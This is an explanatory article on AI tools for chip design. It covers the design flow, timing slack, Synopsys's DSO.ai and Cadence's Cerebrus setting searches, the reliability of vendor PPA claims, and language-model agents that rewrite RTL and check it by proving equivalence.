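# AI chip design tools from Synopsys and Cadence

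## How a chip is designed and what is left to tune

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that engineers use to design, check and lay out computer chips. A large processor holds tens of billions of transistors, too many for any team to position and wire by hand. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) traces the field back to the 1960s and 1970s, when technicians cut each layer of a chip out of red film with craft knives. Synopsys, founded in 1986, automated the translation of code into logic gates, and Cadence, formed in 1988, became the leading supplier of layout tools. Since 2020 both companies have added machine learning to their products, first with tools that search for better software settings (Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus) and later with language-model agents that write circuit code and run the software themselves.

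### From specification to tape-out

The design flow is the sequence of software steps that turns circuit code into a finished layout. A multiplier, a circuit that multiplies two whole numbers, is small enough to follow through every step. Most of the numbers below come from *ECE 5745 Section 3*, a Cornell course exercise that takes a 32-bit multiplier through Synopsys and Cadence tools.

Architects and product managers start by turning the product's requirements into a specification. It sets how many bits each number has, how many clock cycles a result may take, how much power the block may use, how fast it must run, and how much silicon it may occupy. Engineers call the last three PPA, for power, performance and area, and every layout is a tradeoff among them.

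A designer then writes the RTL (register-transfer level code), usually in the language SystemVerilog. RTL describes which values move into the circuit's registers in each clock cycle. A register is a small memory that holds a number from one cycle to the next. The designer's biggest decision here is the circuit's structure, which layout settings will not change later. *Area-Time Tradeoff in a Hardware Multiplier* (2024), a lab exercise from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, asks students for the same 16-bit multiplier in four forms. Two of them deliver the product in a single cycle. The third reuses one adder for up to 16 cycles, which saves area but delays the answer. The fourth performs two additions per cycle and takes up to eight cycles.

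Verification takes the RTL and a set of tests and returns a list of passes and failures. The WPI test feeds in 1,024 random pairs of numbers and checks each product. Two 16-bit numbers can form about 4.3 billion pairs, so the test covers roughly one in four million. Formal verification can cover the untested pairs because it proves a property for every possible input, but Wong and colleagues note that it runs out of capacity on circuits with wide data paths. They estimate that verification takes up to 70% of a project's effort. The verification team decides when the tests have covered enough, and the project then freezes the RTL.

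In the next step, synthesis, software turns the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of standard cells and the connections between them. Standard cells are ready-made small circuits such as logic gates. The software picks them from a library based on targets the engineer sets, such as clock speed. A separate program then proves that the netlist and the RTL compute the same thing.

Place and route turns the netlist into a physical layout by positioning the cells in rows, distributing the clock signal and drawing the wires. The engineer decides the shape of the block and how tightly to pack the cells. Cornell's *ECE 6745 Tutorial 6* sets a target of filling 70% of the space with cells, because at much higher densities the software spends too long optimizing and eventually fails. After this step, the multiplier has 619 cells covering 1,033 square micrometres. Estimates made before place and route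 can be quite inaccurate. A small sorting circuit in Cornell's *ECE 6745 Tutorial 8* had 461 cells after synthesis and 609 after place and route, and its area grew by 18%.

Signoff is the final set of checks on the layout. It reports violations: wires too close together, connections that differ from the netlist, signals that arrive late, and spots where the supply voltage sags. The foundry, the factory that makes chips for other companies, writes the manufacturing rules, so the design team has little say in what counts as a pass. The team must also repeat the timing checks for multiple combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature, known as corners. Cornell's students check one typical corner. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) counts 20 to 30 or more corners for a chip on a 3-nanometre process.

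At tape-out, the company sends the finished design to the foundry as a file of shapes. A multiplier would be one block in a much larger chip. Managers decide whether to tape out because a mistake is expensive. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a second attempt on a leading process costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by 6 to 12 months.

### What a design team has to buy or license

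In a market of about $18 billion, Kundojjala and colleagues put 2025 revenue at $8 billion for Synopsys (roughly 44%), $5.3 billion for Cadence (roughly 29%) and an estimated $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion for Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics (roughly 12 to 14%). TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Slash 10% of Workforce After $35 Billion Ansys Acquisition* (November 2025) carried a forecast for the same year that put Cadence first at 32%, followed by Synopsys at 30%, Siemens at 13% and all other companies at 25%. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from Ansys, an engineering simulation software maker that Synopsys bought in July 2025 and that Kundojjala and colleagues count under Synopsys. By either estimate, the three companies hold at least three quarters of the market.

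The totals hide how concentrated single steps are. Kundojjala and colleagues give these shares by product, except for place and route, where the description comes from Wong and colleagues:

| Step | Leading products |
|---|---|
| Simulation for verification | Synopsys VCS 45–50%, Cadence Xcelium 40–45% |
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler 84–85% |
| Place and route | Synopsys IC Compiler II and Cadence Innovus, together nearly every advanced chip |
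| Timing signoff | Synopsys PrimeTime, over 90% |
| Checks against foundry rules | Siemens Calibre, over 85% |

Foundries reinforce the pattern by requiring particular signoff products before they accept a design.

To produce a layout that a factory can make, the team needs both software and a process design kit (PDK), the foundry's package of rules and models for one manufacturing process. The kit contains the dimensions and pin positions of each standard cell, tables of delay and power for each corner, models of the transistors, data on the resistance and capacitance of wires, and thousands of geometric rules. Apart from a few open kits, foundries release PDKs only under non-disclosure agreements. According to Wong and colleagues, anchor customers such as Apple get access three or more years before production, ordinary customers get it later, and universities may receive parts of a kit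 many years after the process has matured. Google and the foundry SkyWater published an open kit in 2020 for a 130-nanometre process more than 20 years old. Cornell's multiplier uses FreePDK, an open 45-nanometre teaching kit that matches no real factory's process, so nobody could manufacture that layout as it stands.

The third input that chip companies buy is circuit designs. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30% of the RTL in a typical large chip is designed specifically for that chip. The rest consists of older designs and blocks licensed from other companies, such as processor cores from Arm or USB and memory controllers from Synopsys. A company would need a specialist team to design its own controller for a standard such as PCIe, which links processors to other devices, and to prove that the controller complies. In the first quarter of 2026, licensed blocks brought in 41%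 of the industry's $5.75 billion revenue, while software for physical design and its verification brought in 13%, according to the ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Access to all three inputs matters for newcomers and for the Chinese firms that US export controls target.

### Slack and the price of a faster clock

Once the team has the software, kit and blocks, it still has to choose a clock speed and find out whether the layout can run at that speed. The team measures this by timing slack, which is the time available for a signal to travel from one register to the next minus the time it needs.

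Cornell set a clock period of 0.600 nanoseconds for the multiplier. The receiving register's input must be steady for 0.029 ns before the clock tick, and the tick reaches that register 0.014 ns early, which leaves 0.557 ns for the signal to arrive. The signal takes 0.554 ns on the slowest route, called the critical path, including about 0.39 ns in the adder's gates. The slack, or time left over, is 0.003 ns, so the block only just meets its target.

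Suppose the team now ran the same layout with a clock period of 0.500 ns. The time available would shrink to 0.457 ns, the signal would still take 0.554 ns, and the slack would be −0.097 ns. The register would store its input before the adder had settled, so the multiplier could return wrong answers. A block with negative slack fails at its target speed, though it may work at a lower one. The achievable period is the target minus the slack, according to lecture notes by Baas at the University of California, Davis. In this case it is 0.500 + 0.097 = 0.597 ns, or about 1.7 gigahertz instead of 2. For a whole block, engineers usually track the worst negative slack on any path and the total over all failing paths.

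Synthesis and layout software can often rescue a failing path by swapping in larger, stronger gates, adding buffers to long wires or rearranging the logic. But larger gates take more area and have more capacitance to charge at each switch, as *Week 11 Part 1*, a primer for a Harvard course (Janapa Reddi and Tschand, 2024), explains. Comparing the Cornell exercise with an earlier version, *ECE 5745 Section 3* (Batten, 2020), gives a rough idea of the extra area. The multiplier took 896 square micrometres at a relaxed 2.0 ns clock and 1,033 at 0.6 ns, about 15% more. The course changed its flow between the two versions, which may account for some of the difference.

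Power rises much more steeply. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency. Going from 2.0 ns to 0.6 ns raises the frequency 3.3 times, so switching power also rises 3.3 times at the same voltage, even without counting the larger gates. The energy per multiplication changes far less, since each one finishes sooner. Whether the speed is worth the extra heat and silicon depends on the product, but the team wants to avoid any layout that another beats on every measure. Engineers call the remaining layouts the Pareto front.

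### Why engineers run the flow many times

The first run rarely reaches that front or even meets timing. Kundojjala and colleagues describe dozens of place-and-route iterations over two to three months for an advanced chip.

Chip design involves tuning as well as repair. *ORFS-agent* (2025) describes a research system that adjusts 12 settings in the open-source OpenROAD flow, including the clock period, how tightly to pack the cells, whether to run an extra placement pass, and how many registers share one branch of the clock network (10 to 40). These settings interact. Packing the cells more tightly shortens the wires until some region runs out of room for them. Wires there must then detour, and a path that used to meet its timing target misses it. The best packing density therefore depends on how the software spreads the cells, and a value that helped one block may hurt the next. In *AI-Assisted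 Chip Design Tutorial*, Diamantidis (2024) describes the results as noisy and discontinuous, so a small change in a setting can make them jump. Diamantidis works for Synopsys, which sells a product meant to address this problem, but Janapa Reddi and Tschand make a similar point about repairs, noting that fixing one timing path may break another.

The layout stages run in a fixed sequence, each with its own settings (*AgenticPD*, 2026). An engineer who changes a late stage can start from a saved intermediate result, but changing the floorplan means rerunning every stage after it.

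The whole flow takes 5 to 10 minutes for Cornell's multiplier. On real designs, the tools often take hours or days per run, according to *CROP* (2025), a paper on tuning with language models.

If there are 12 settings with only 4 possible values each, there are 4^12 = 16,777,216 combinations. If each run takes 10 hours and there are enough computers and licences for 50 runs at once, trying them all would take about 3.36 million hours, or 383 years. Doing 500 runs would take 100 hours, just over four days, and cover 0.003% of the combinations.

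Engineers have traditionally relied on experience and changed a few settings at a time. Varying each of the 12 settings alone from a common starting point takes only 37 runs, one for the starting point and three for each setting. This would find the best combination if the settings acted independently, but here they interact. Synopsys says this kind of manual exploration typically takes many weeks.

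Synopsys also describes the space of possible chip designs as trillions of times larger than the game of Go, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a good layout. If an engineer picked 500 combinations of settings at random, the chance that at least one fell in the best 1% would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. For the best 0.01%, it would be about 5%. A fair test of any search method therefore compares it with random picks on the same budget, as well as with the default settings.

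The benefit of extra tuning varies from block to block. *Re2MaP* (2025), which presents a method for placing large components such as memories, reports 50 tuning trials on each of two small designs. Each trial took about 30 minutes, with earlier results guiding the choice of later settings. On one design, the worst negative slack improved by 44.7%. On the other, it improved by only about 2%, from −1.06 to −1.04 ns, but violations of the manufacturing rules fell from 153 to 83.

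## How DSO.ai and Cerebrus search for better settings, and what they gained

In the *Re2MaP* trials, earlier results guided the choice of later settings. Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus are commercial products that use the same procedure. Both run the design flow many times and normally leave the RTL unchanged.

### From Go to chip layout

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Three Synopsys engineers, Joe Walston, Stelios Diamantidis and Thomas Andersen, began investigating whether its learning method could also improve chip designs. According to Synopsys' *How AI Revolutionized EDA Tools and Silicon Chip Design* (2023), Sassine Ghazi, then head of the design group, set a six-month deadline for a working version, and a team of eight met it. Ghazi wanted recruits from outside EDA because he feared specialists would fall back on the industry's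 usual methods.

Synopsys announced DSO.ai, short for Design Space Optimization AI, on 11 March 2020 (Synopsys, 2020). According to the consultancy CIMdata, only selected partners had it at first, and Synopsys planned a wider release for the second half of the year. Cadence launched Cerebrus in July 2021.

In March 2023 Synopsys combined DSO.ai with similar tools for other steps under the name Synopsys.ai. VSO.ai looks for verification tests that exercise new behaviour, and TSO.ai generates the test patterns that reveal defects in manufactured chips. ASO.ai works on analog circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio waves. Tom's Hardware also lists 3DSO.ai, for stacked chips. At the suite's launch, Synopsys (2023) quoted the Japanese chipmaker Renesas as reporting up to a tenfold improvement in reducing coverage holes, the circuit behaviours that no test has yet exercised.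 Guided search can save time because random tests often repeat each other. In an example from Diamantidis, random tests needed more than 1,000 passes to reach a coverage target, and a guided search cut the work from days to hours.

### What happens during a search

The engineer first decides what the tool may change and what counts as a good result. In Synopsys' *Understanding the Role of AI in Chip Design* (2021), Walston dismisses the idea that DSO.ai is a "big green button" and says the user determines which choices to explore. Those choices can go well beyond software settings. In *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Optimization for Superior Performance, Power and Productivity in Chip Design* (2022), Andersen includes the selection of standard cells, the position of large blocks, the structure of the clock network, the supply voltage and the layers of metal available for wiring. Diamantidis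 calls the method semi-automatic because setting all this up takes real work.

The tool then launches a batch of runs in parallel, on the company's own servers or rented ones. DSO.ai uses Synopsys's Fusion Compiler and IC Compiler II to draw the layouts, while Cerebrus uses Cadence's synthesis, layout and signoff products. The power and timing figures therefore come from the same software an engineer would use by hand, so they are more reliable than a neural network's estimates but take longer to obtain.

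*DSO.ai* (Verma, 2024) describes a central model that receives timing, power and area figures from each run as it progresses, along with more detailed data such as maps of wire congestion. The model can let a run continue, split it into several variants, change its settings or stop it. Suppose a 10-hour run takes 4 hours to reach a finished placement. If the tool then stops 30 of 50 runs because they look too congested to wire, it frees 180 machine-hours, enough for 18 more complete runs. The risk is that some of the stopped runs would have turned out well.

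To choose the next settings, both companies use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things and receiving a score. It has three basic parts:

- The state is the situation in which the program has to choose. In Verma's example, this is the netlist that comes out of synthesis.
- The action is the choice, such as a set of options for placement.
- The reward is the score that follows. After placement, it might reflect how congested the layout is.

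The placed netlist then becomes the new state, and the program picks an action for the next stage. Over many runs, it learns which actions tend to lead to the highest total reward, including rewards that arrive several stages later. For example, a loosely packed placement may look wasteful at first but give the best timing after wiring, and a program that optimized only the immediate score would reject it.

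The tools can also reuse what they learn in one search in later ones. Verma calls the first search on a new design a cold start. When the designers revise the RTL and produce a new netlist, the tool makes a warm start from what it learned on the previous version, and for tape-out it can rerun the best known settings. Synopsys says it uses more computing early in a project, when many choices are still open, and less later. *Cadence Cerebrus to Enable Chip Design with ML* (Cutress, 2021) reports that an untrained Cerebrus model needs 50 to 200 iterations. A company can shorten this by reusing a model from an earlier design, but only if, among other conditions, the two designs use the same process design kit and have a similar structure. A model trained on a 12-nanometre controller may be of little use on a 3-nanometre processor.

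Synopsys and Cadence disclose little beyond this outline, not enough for an outsider to rebuild either product. Diamantidis explains that some reinforcement-learning programs estimate how valuable each action is, while others directly adjust the probability of choosing it. Neither Verma nor Andersen specifies which approach DSO.ai takes, how it calculates the reward or how many runs it saves by reusing earlier lessons.

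Academic work on tuning is easier to check. Agnesina, Chang and Lim (2020), in *VLSI Placement Parameter Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to choose the settings of a commercial placement tool. On circuits outside its training data, the program produced wiring up to 11% shorter than a human engineer's, but at most 2.5% shorter than an existing automatic tuner's. This suggests that a simpler automated search would have captured most of the gain over the engineer. Reinforcement learning helped more with speed, since the trained program needed one placement run and the tuner needed about 50.

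### How the weights decide the winner

A search tool needs some rule for ranking layouts that are good in different ways. The following formula is an illustration and does not come from Synopsys or Cadence:

cost = 0.6 × relative power + 0.4 × relative area, plus 1 if timing fails

Power and area are relative to the engineer's existing layout, so that layout has a cost of 1. Lower values are better. Run A uses 8% less power but 1% more area, and run B uses 3% less power and 5% less area.

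| | Relative power | Relative area | Cost with 0.6 on power | Cost with 0.6 on area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| Run B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.962 | 0.958 |

Run A has the better score with the original weights. If the engineer swaps them, run B has the better score, although neither layout has changed. The two tie when power has a weight of about 0.545. A third run that saved 15% of the power and 10% of the area but failed timing would score 0.87 plus a penalty of 1, or 1.87, so the tool would discard it.

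A "PPA gain" therefore means little unless the company also gives the weights. Diamantidis describes one exploration of floorplans that produced a layout 18% smaller than the starting point, another that ran 15% faster, and a compromise that was 8% faster and 11% smaller. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. Diamantidis warns that the examples come partly from research and may not reflect what the products do.

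### What customers reported

When it launched Cerebrus, Cadence (2021) promised up to 10 times the productivity of manual work and up to 20% better power, performance and area (PPA), but did not say how it combined the three quantities. When DSO.ai reached 100 commercial tape-outs, Synopsys (2023) reported productivity gains of more than 3 times and up to 25% lower total power.

Individual results are more useful because they at least specify a quantity. They come from the two vendors' announcements, Verma's and Cutress's accounts, and Pell's *AI chip design used to optimize Samsung's latest mobile products*.

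| Customer and tool | Block and process | Baseline | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, DSO.ai | Mobile design, unnamed advanced process | Target frequency | Over 100 MHz above target | Pell |
| SK hynix, DSO.ai | Recent project, process not given | Not given | 15% less cell area, 5% smaller die | Synopsys |
| STMicroelectronics, DSO.ai | Arm processor core, process not given | Not given | Over 3 times the productivity in exploring PPA | Synopsys |
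| Unnamed, DSO.ai | High-performance computing design, 5 nm | Not given | 3% less total power | Verma |
| Unnamed, DSO.ai | Xeon (Intel's server processor line), advanced process | Not given | 5% less total power | Verma |
| Samsung Foundry, Cerebrus | Some of its most critical blocks, process not given | Many months of manual effort | Over 8% less power | Cadence |
| Renesas, Cerebrus | Block and process not given | Not given | Over 10% better performance | Cadence |
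| Renesas, Cerebrus | Processor, advanced process | Not given | 75% better total negative slack | Cadence |
| MediaTek, Cerebrus | One block of a larger chip, advanced process | Not given | 5% less die area, over 6% less power | Cadence |
| Unnamed, Cerebrus | Mobile processor, 5 nm | Hand-tuned design, partly a prediction | 420 MHz faster, 62 mW less total power | Cutress |
| Unnamed, Cerebrus | 2 GHz processor core, 12 nm | Not given | 17% less leakage power | Cutress |

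The savings in total power range from 3% to a little over 8%, well below the advertised maximums of 20% and 25%. They are still valuable, because a chip company would struggle to find another 5% late in a project and a data centre pays for the extra power every hour. The 5 nm mobile processor improved more in speed, going from about 3.08 GHz to 3.5 GHz, a gain of close to 14%, while using about 3% less power.

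Some of the larger percentages describe small or partial quantities. If total negative slack, the sum of the timing shortfalls on all failing paths, improved from −40 to −10 nanoseconds, the gain would be 75%, but the block would still fail timing. Leakage, the power a circuit wastes even when nothing switches, is only part of its total power. Andersen and Diamantidis both present a case in which DSO.ai found a layout with 30% less leakage than the best manual result. If leakage made up a tenth of that block's power, the saving would be 3% of the total.

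The gain was similarly diluted in a real SK hynix product, where the total area of the standard cells shrank by 15% but the die shrank by only 5%. This may be because the cells cover about a third of the die, and the search didn't change the memory arrays and connections that take up the rest.

Better settings also cannot make up for a poor circuit structure. Diamantidis describes an experiment in which Synopsys first tuned the layout of fixed RTL and improved power by up to 7% or clock speed by up to 5%. When the search could also choose among different versions of the RTL, it produced a design with 18% more megahertz per milliwatt than the baseline. But somebody has to write and verify every version, and verifying even one is hard.

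### How far to trust the numbers

Nearly all of these results reached the public through Synopsys or Cadence, and companies don't publicize disappointing trials. An average over all customers would be much more informative than a list of successes, but neither vendor has given one. The closest is a claim of "100% Better Results" in Verma's slides, with no sample size or definition of "better". Four years after the original Cerebrus launch, Cadence (2025) again used the phrase "up to 20%" for Cerebrus AI Studio, a newer version of the product. Buyers can learn little about the typical block from this unchanged best-case figure.

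The baselines are a bigger problem. Samsung's extra 100 MHz is relative to a target that may have been cautious. In the 5 nm processor case, one engineer worked for 10 days, but the figure for doing it manually, almost a dozen engineers over several months, was a forecast. Synopsys's own productivity figures also vary widely. STMicroelectronics reported a factor of 3, Verma's slides give a factor of 10, and Andersen contrasts a few days of automatic search with more than 100 engineer-months. These figures probably measure different things, such as calendar time and staff time.

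Andersen and Diamantidis's leakage result took hundreds of trials, whereas engineers working by hand typically manage dozens. At 10 hours each, 200 trials would use 2,000 machine-hours, plus enough software licences to run them in parallel. With that much extra computing, some of the improvement would appear however the tool chose its settings. Even 200 random picks would have about an 87% chance of including one of the best 1% of settings. None of the customer results includes a random search with the same computing budget, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain comes from learning and how much from running more trials.

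Customers could publish such comparisons, but licence terms may discourage them. EDA licences have commonly restricted the publication of benchmark results, and academics often hide the names of commercial products in their papers. It is unclear whether current contracts for DSO.ai and Cerebrus include this restriction. Synopsys' *Deliver Better, Faster, Cheaper Semiconductors with DSO.ai* directs readers to customer presentations, but only account holders can open them.

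Outsiders did test Google's reinforcement-learning claims for AlphaChip, and the results are disputed. AlphaChip positions large blocks, such as memories, on the chip and does not tune settings. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that it matched or beat human engineers in under six hours. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the unpublished parts of the method and compared it with alternatives on public circuits. A Cadence placement tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique based on random moves, did better in most of their tests. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the test had skipped training on earlier designs, used far less computing power and stopped the training too soon. Outsiders could not settle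 the dispute by repeating Google's experiment, because its training used proprietary chip designs. The two sides disagreed about prior training, computing budgets and baselines, all of which the published results for DSO.ai and Cerebrus usually leave out.

The vendors' best defense is that customers keep using the tools. Synopsys said in 2023 that nine of the ten largest semiconductor companies used its AI suite. Cadence (2025) reported nearly 50 new Cerebrus customers in one quarter. *Synopsys Q2 FY 2025 Results Show AI-Led Growth, Design IP Surge* (Blanchard, 2025) noted new DSO.ai wins in flagship processor and graphics chip projects. Renesas adopted DSO.ai in April 2021, when Synopsys (2021) could quote only expected benefits, and by the following year it was also using Cerebrus in production. Such companies can compare the tools privately on their own designs, with real money at stake.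 Their continued use is good evidence that the tools are worth paying for, but weaker evidence of large PPA gains, because a company short of engineers might buy either product to reach the same result with fewer people.

Synopsys reported 100 tape-outs for DSO.ai by January 2023, and Verma's 2024 slides put the number above 400. Cadence claimed more than 1,000 for Cerebrus in April 2025. A failed chip can cost tens of millions of dollars, so these numbers show that many customers trusted the layouts enough to manufacture them. It's unclear from the counts how many blocks the tool tuned on each chip, or whether an ordinary flow would have done nearly as well.

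The counts are also hard to compare because their scope changes. In spring 2023, Synopsys reported 160 chip designs for the whole Synopsys.ai suite alongside the 100 or more for DSO.ai. I-Connect007's *Cadence Launches ChipStack AI Super Agent for Next-Gen Chip Design*, from February 2026, again gives "over 1,000 tapeouts", but for Cerebrus, the Verisium verification platform and Cadence's other AI products combined. By October, Cadence (2026) was highlighting more than 100 customer engagements for its language-model agents in its quarterly results, with no new count for Cerebrus. In July, Synopsys (2026) also announced agents, which tune Fusion Compiler runs themselves, and reported improved results without giving a figure.

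## How language-model agents write circuits and run the design software

A design agent is a language model connected to EDA tools. It can edit the RTL, start a synthesis run, read the report and choose its next edit. This lets it change the circuit itself, whereas a search tool such as DSO.ai changes the tool settings for a fixed circuit.

Synthesis can rearrange the gates between two registers, but it normally keeps the number of clock cycles the designer specified. An agent can also change the number of cycles, and it can write alternative versions of the RTL, which somebody had to supply in Diamantidis's experiment.

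### One pass through the cycle

Suppose an engineer wants to shrink a block that contains two of Cornell's 32-bit multipliers, each covering 1,033 square micrometres, while keeping the same 0.6 ns clock period. The engineer gives the agent the RTL, the goal, the clock period and access to the tools.

The agent reads the code and finds that the two multipliers never work in the same cycle. It edits the RTL so that both jobs share one multiplier, with selectors at the inputs to pick the right pair of numbers. It then checks that the block still behaves as before and runs synthesis. If the selectors take 120 square micrometres, the area falls by 44%, from 2,066 to 1,153 square micrometres. But the selectors also add delay. If they add 0.05 ns to a path that had only 0.003 ns to spare, the slack becomes −0.047 ns and the block fails timing.

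The agent finds the negative slack in the report and revises the code. It might move the selection to the previous cycle, before the numbers enter the multiplier's input registers, and then repeat the check and the synthesis run. Once the block meets its targets, the agent hands the new code and the reports to the engineer, who decides whether to accept the change. The area is still an estimate, because nobody has placed or wired the new version.

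*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a processor that agents developed at the University of Tokyo on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. One change missed its timing by 0.291 ns at 130 MHz, which would have limited the processor to about 125 MHz. The coordinating model requested that the new data be kept separate from the instruction queue, and another agent moved it to its own small memory. The final processor, which includes this revision, met its timing with 0.003 ns to spare.

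### Why a proof of equivalence is stronger than passing tests

A smaller circuit is useful only if its outputs are correct, so the cycle depends on the behaviour check. The strongest version is equivalence checking, in which software tries to prove that the old and new circuits produce the same outputs for every input.

A circuit that computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c) uses three gates. An agent could replace it with a AND (b OR c), which needs only two. The checker feeds the same inputs to both versions and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever they disagree. It then uses a solver to search for an input that makes this gate output 1. None of the eight possible inputs does, so the versions are equivalent. If the agent had written a OR (b AND c) instead, the solver would have found a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, where the old circuit gives 0 and the new one gives 1. The agent can use that counterexample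 to repair its code.

Two 32-bit numbers can form about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A solver avoids this by reasoning about the logic to rule out enormous groups of inputs at once. Matching each register in the old design with one in the new also helps, because the tool can then compare the small pieces of logic between registers. Multipliers are still difficult, and a checker may run out of time before reaching an answer.

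Tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. If an edit broke a 16-bit multiplier for one pair of numbers in 10,000, the 1,024 random pairs in the WPI exercise would miss the error about 90% of the time. A million random pairs would almost certainly catch it. But if the error affected only one of the 4.3 billion possible pairs, a million random pairs would miss it 99.98% of the time.

The proof only compares the new circuit with the old one, so it won't catch bugs carried over from the old one. It may also rest on assumptions. In the shared-multiplier example, the two versions match only if the two jobs never arrive in the same cycle. If the agent tells the checker to assume this and the assumption is false, the proof doesn't show that the circuits match in actual use, so an engineer should review the assumptions as well as the result.

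Edits that change how many cycles a circuit takes need a different comparison. If an edit shortens a multiplier from two cycles to one, its output will differ from the old version's at almost every clock tick, even if every result is correct. The checker must compare each new result with the one the old version produces a cycle later, and the surrounding circuits must be able to accept the earlier result. When an agent writes RTL from a written specification, there is no old circuit to compare it with, so the team has to rely on tests, proofs of individual properties, or a separate reference model.

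### What Cadence and Synopsys offer

Cerebrus AI Studio, which Cadence launched in 2025, is the closest of the new products to a search tool. It extends Cerebrus to several blocks at once, so one engineer can supervise more of a chip's layout. ChipStack, launched in February 2026, works earlier in the design flow, and its first version focused on verification and debugging.

In September, Cadence announced a ChipStack agent that writes RTL from a specification and updates old RTL to meet new requirements. The press release, which Design & Reuse reprinted as *Cadence Expands ChipStack AI Super Agent with a New Agent*, reports that in early evaluations the agent's designs averaged 24% less area and 18% less power than those from a general-purpose language model working alone. A comparison with an expert's code could look quite different. If the general model's circuit were 30% larger than the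 expert's, a 24% cut would make Cadence's circuit almost the same size as the expert's (1.30 × 0.76 = 0.99). If it were 50% larger, Cadence's would still be 14% larger than the expert's.

Cadence also claims "100% functionally accurate RTL" but does not explain how it checked this. Honda's research division is evaluating the agent for car chips and has not published measured savings. Cadence expected to give selected customers early access in the last quarter of 2026.

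Maestro, announced on 28 October, is a family of models that power Cadence's agents. Cadence trains them by reinforcement learning, using results from its EDA tools as feedback. DSO.ai and Cerebrus learn which settings suit a design, whereas this training is meant to make the models better at chip design in general. Design & Reuse's *Cadence Introduces Maestro, a Domain-Specialized AI Model Portfolio* reports up to 30% better quality of results, which it does not define, and up to five times the token efficiency of a general-purpose model. Tokens are the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes, so using fewer of them lowers the computing bill. Customers can run the system in the cloud or on servers they control. The Japanese chip company Socionext is deploying InnoStack, Cadence's agent for physical design, in production and expects up to five times the productivity.

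Synopsys announced its AgentEngineer products on 28 September, covering verification, layout, analog circuits and manufacturing, among other areas. The products run on Autopilot, a platform that coordinates the agents, stores what they learn for later sessions and controls their access to data. Customers can use models from Synopsys or from other companies.

Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents* lists customer results of up to 50 times faster verification closure (the point at which a team has met its verification goals) and a 30% productivity boost. The 50-fold speedup probably applies to a narrow task or an unusually good case. If verification took 70% of a project's effort, as Wong and colleagues estimate it can, and all of it became 50 times faster, the whole project would need about 31% of the original effort, and productivity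 would more than triple instead of rising by 30%.

Two days later, Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a specialized model that they will train to operate Synopsys's tools directly. An engineer would set a goal, such as lower power or complete verification, and review the result after the agents had run the tools and made changes. Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* sets out the main terms:

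- **Licence:** OpenAI licenses Synopsys's EDA tools to develop the model, under a multi-year agreement.
- **Revenue:** The companies will sell the model jointly and share the revenue. They have not announced the split.
- **Hosting:** The model will run on infrastructure hosted by OpenAI. Customers will buy computing, the model and EDA licences as a bundle.
- **Customer data:** The companies promise not to train the model on customers' data and to encrypt it in storage and in transit. Customers can set retention periods and permissions and keep audit records.

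Under the hosting arrangement, a chip company must trust OpenAI with at least some of its unreleased design. Cadence's on-premises option may avoid this. Early work with large chip companies had begun by the time of the announcement, but the partners gave no date for general release.

### What OpenAI's models changed in real chips

OpenAI had already used its models on Jalapeño, a chip for running trained language models. OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip with Broadcom in June. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported working chips and credited AI with helping to optimize their arithmetic circuits. OpenAI first gave figures for the circuits on 18 November, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The figures below come from a Chinese news report on that publication, 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026).

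The work began in early 2025 with GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models. In the chip's vector unit, the model changed adders, multipliers, the logic that converts between number formats, and how work is divided between clock cycles. In the matrix unit, it redesigned floating-point circuits and circuits that multiply and add many low-precision numbers.

One multiplier shrank by about 15% after synthesis and now produces its result in one clock cycle instead of two, although doing the same work in less time normally takes more area. The report does not describe the new circuit, but some of the saving likely came from removing the registers that a two-cycle multiplier needs to hold intermediate results. Simpler logic would have to account for the rest. The old version may also have left part of each clock period unused, which would have made the work easier to fit into one cycle.

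The shorter delay helps most when each calculation depends on the previous result. Ten such multiplications would take 10 cycles instead of 20. For independent multiplications, the gain could be much smaller, because a two-cycle circuit may be able to start a new one every cycle. A redesigned adder also took up about 15% less area but kept its two-cycle delay.

OpenAI then worked with AMD on important blocks of its flagship graphics processor (GPU). The models rewrote the SystemVerilog code and used Synopsys tools to check that its function was unchanged and to compare power, performance and area. AMD had already optimized these blocks heavily, so the baseline was much harder to beat than the one in Cadence's RTL trial. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 14% in under five months and says this would usually take about a year.

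| Circuit | Reported gain | What the number measures | Progress towards silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño multiplier | About 15% less area, one cycle instead of two | Standard-cell area after synthesis | No separate silicon result |
| Jalapeño vector unit | About 13% less standard-cell area | OpenAI's estimate | Changes confirmed in manufactured chips |
| Jalapeño matrix unit | About 10% less standard-cell area | OpenAI's estimate | Changes confirmed in manufactured chips |
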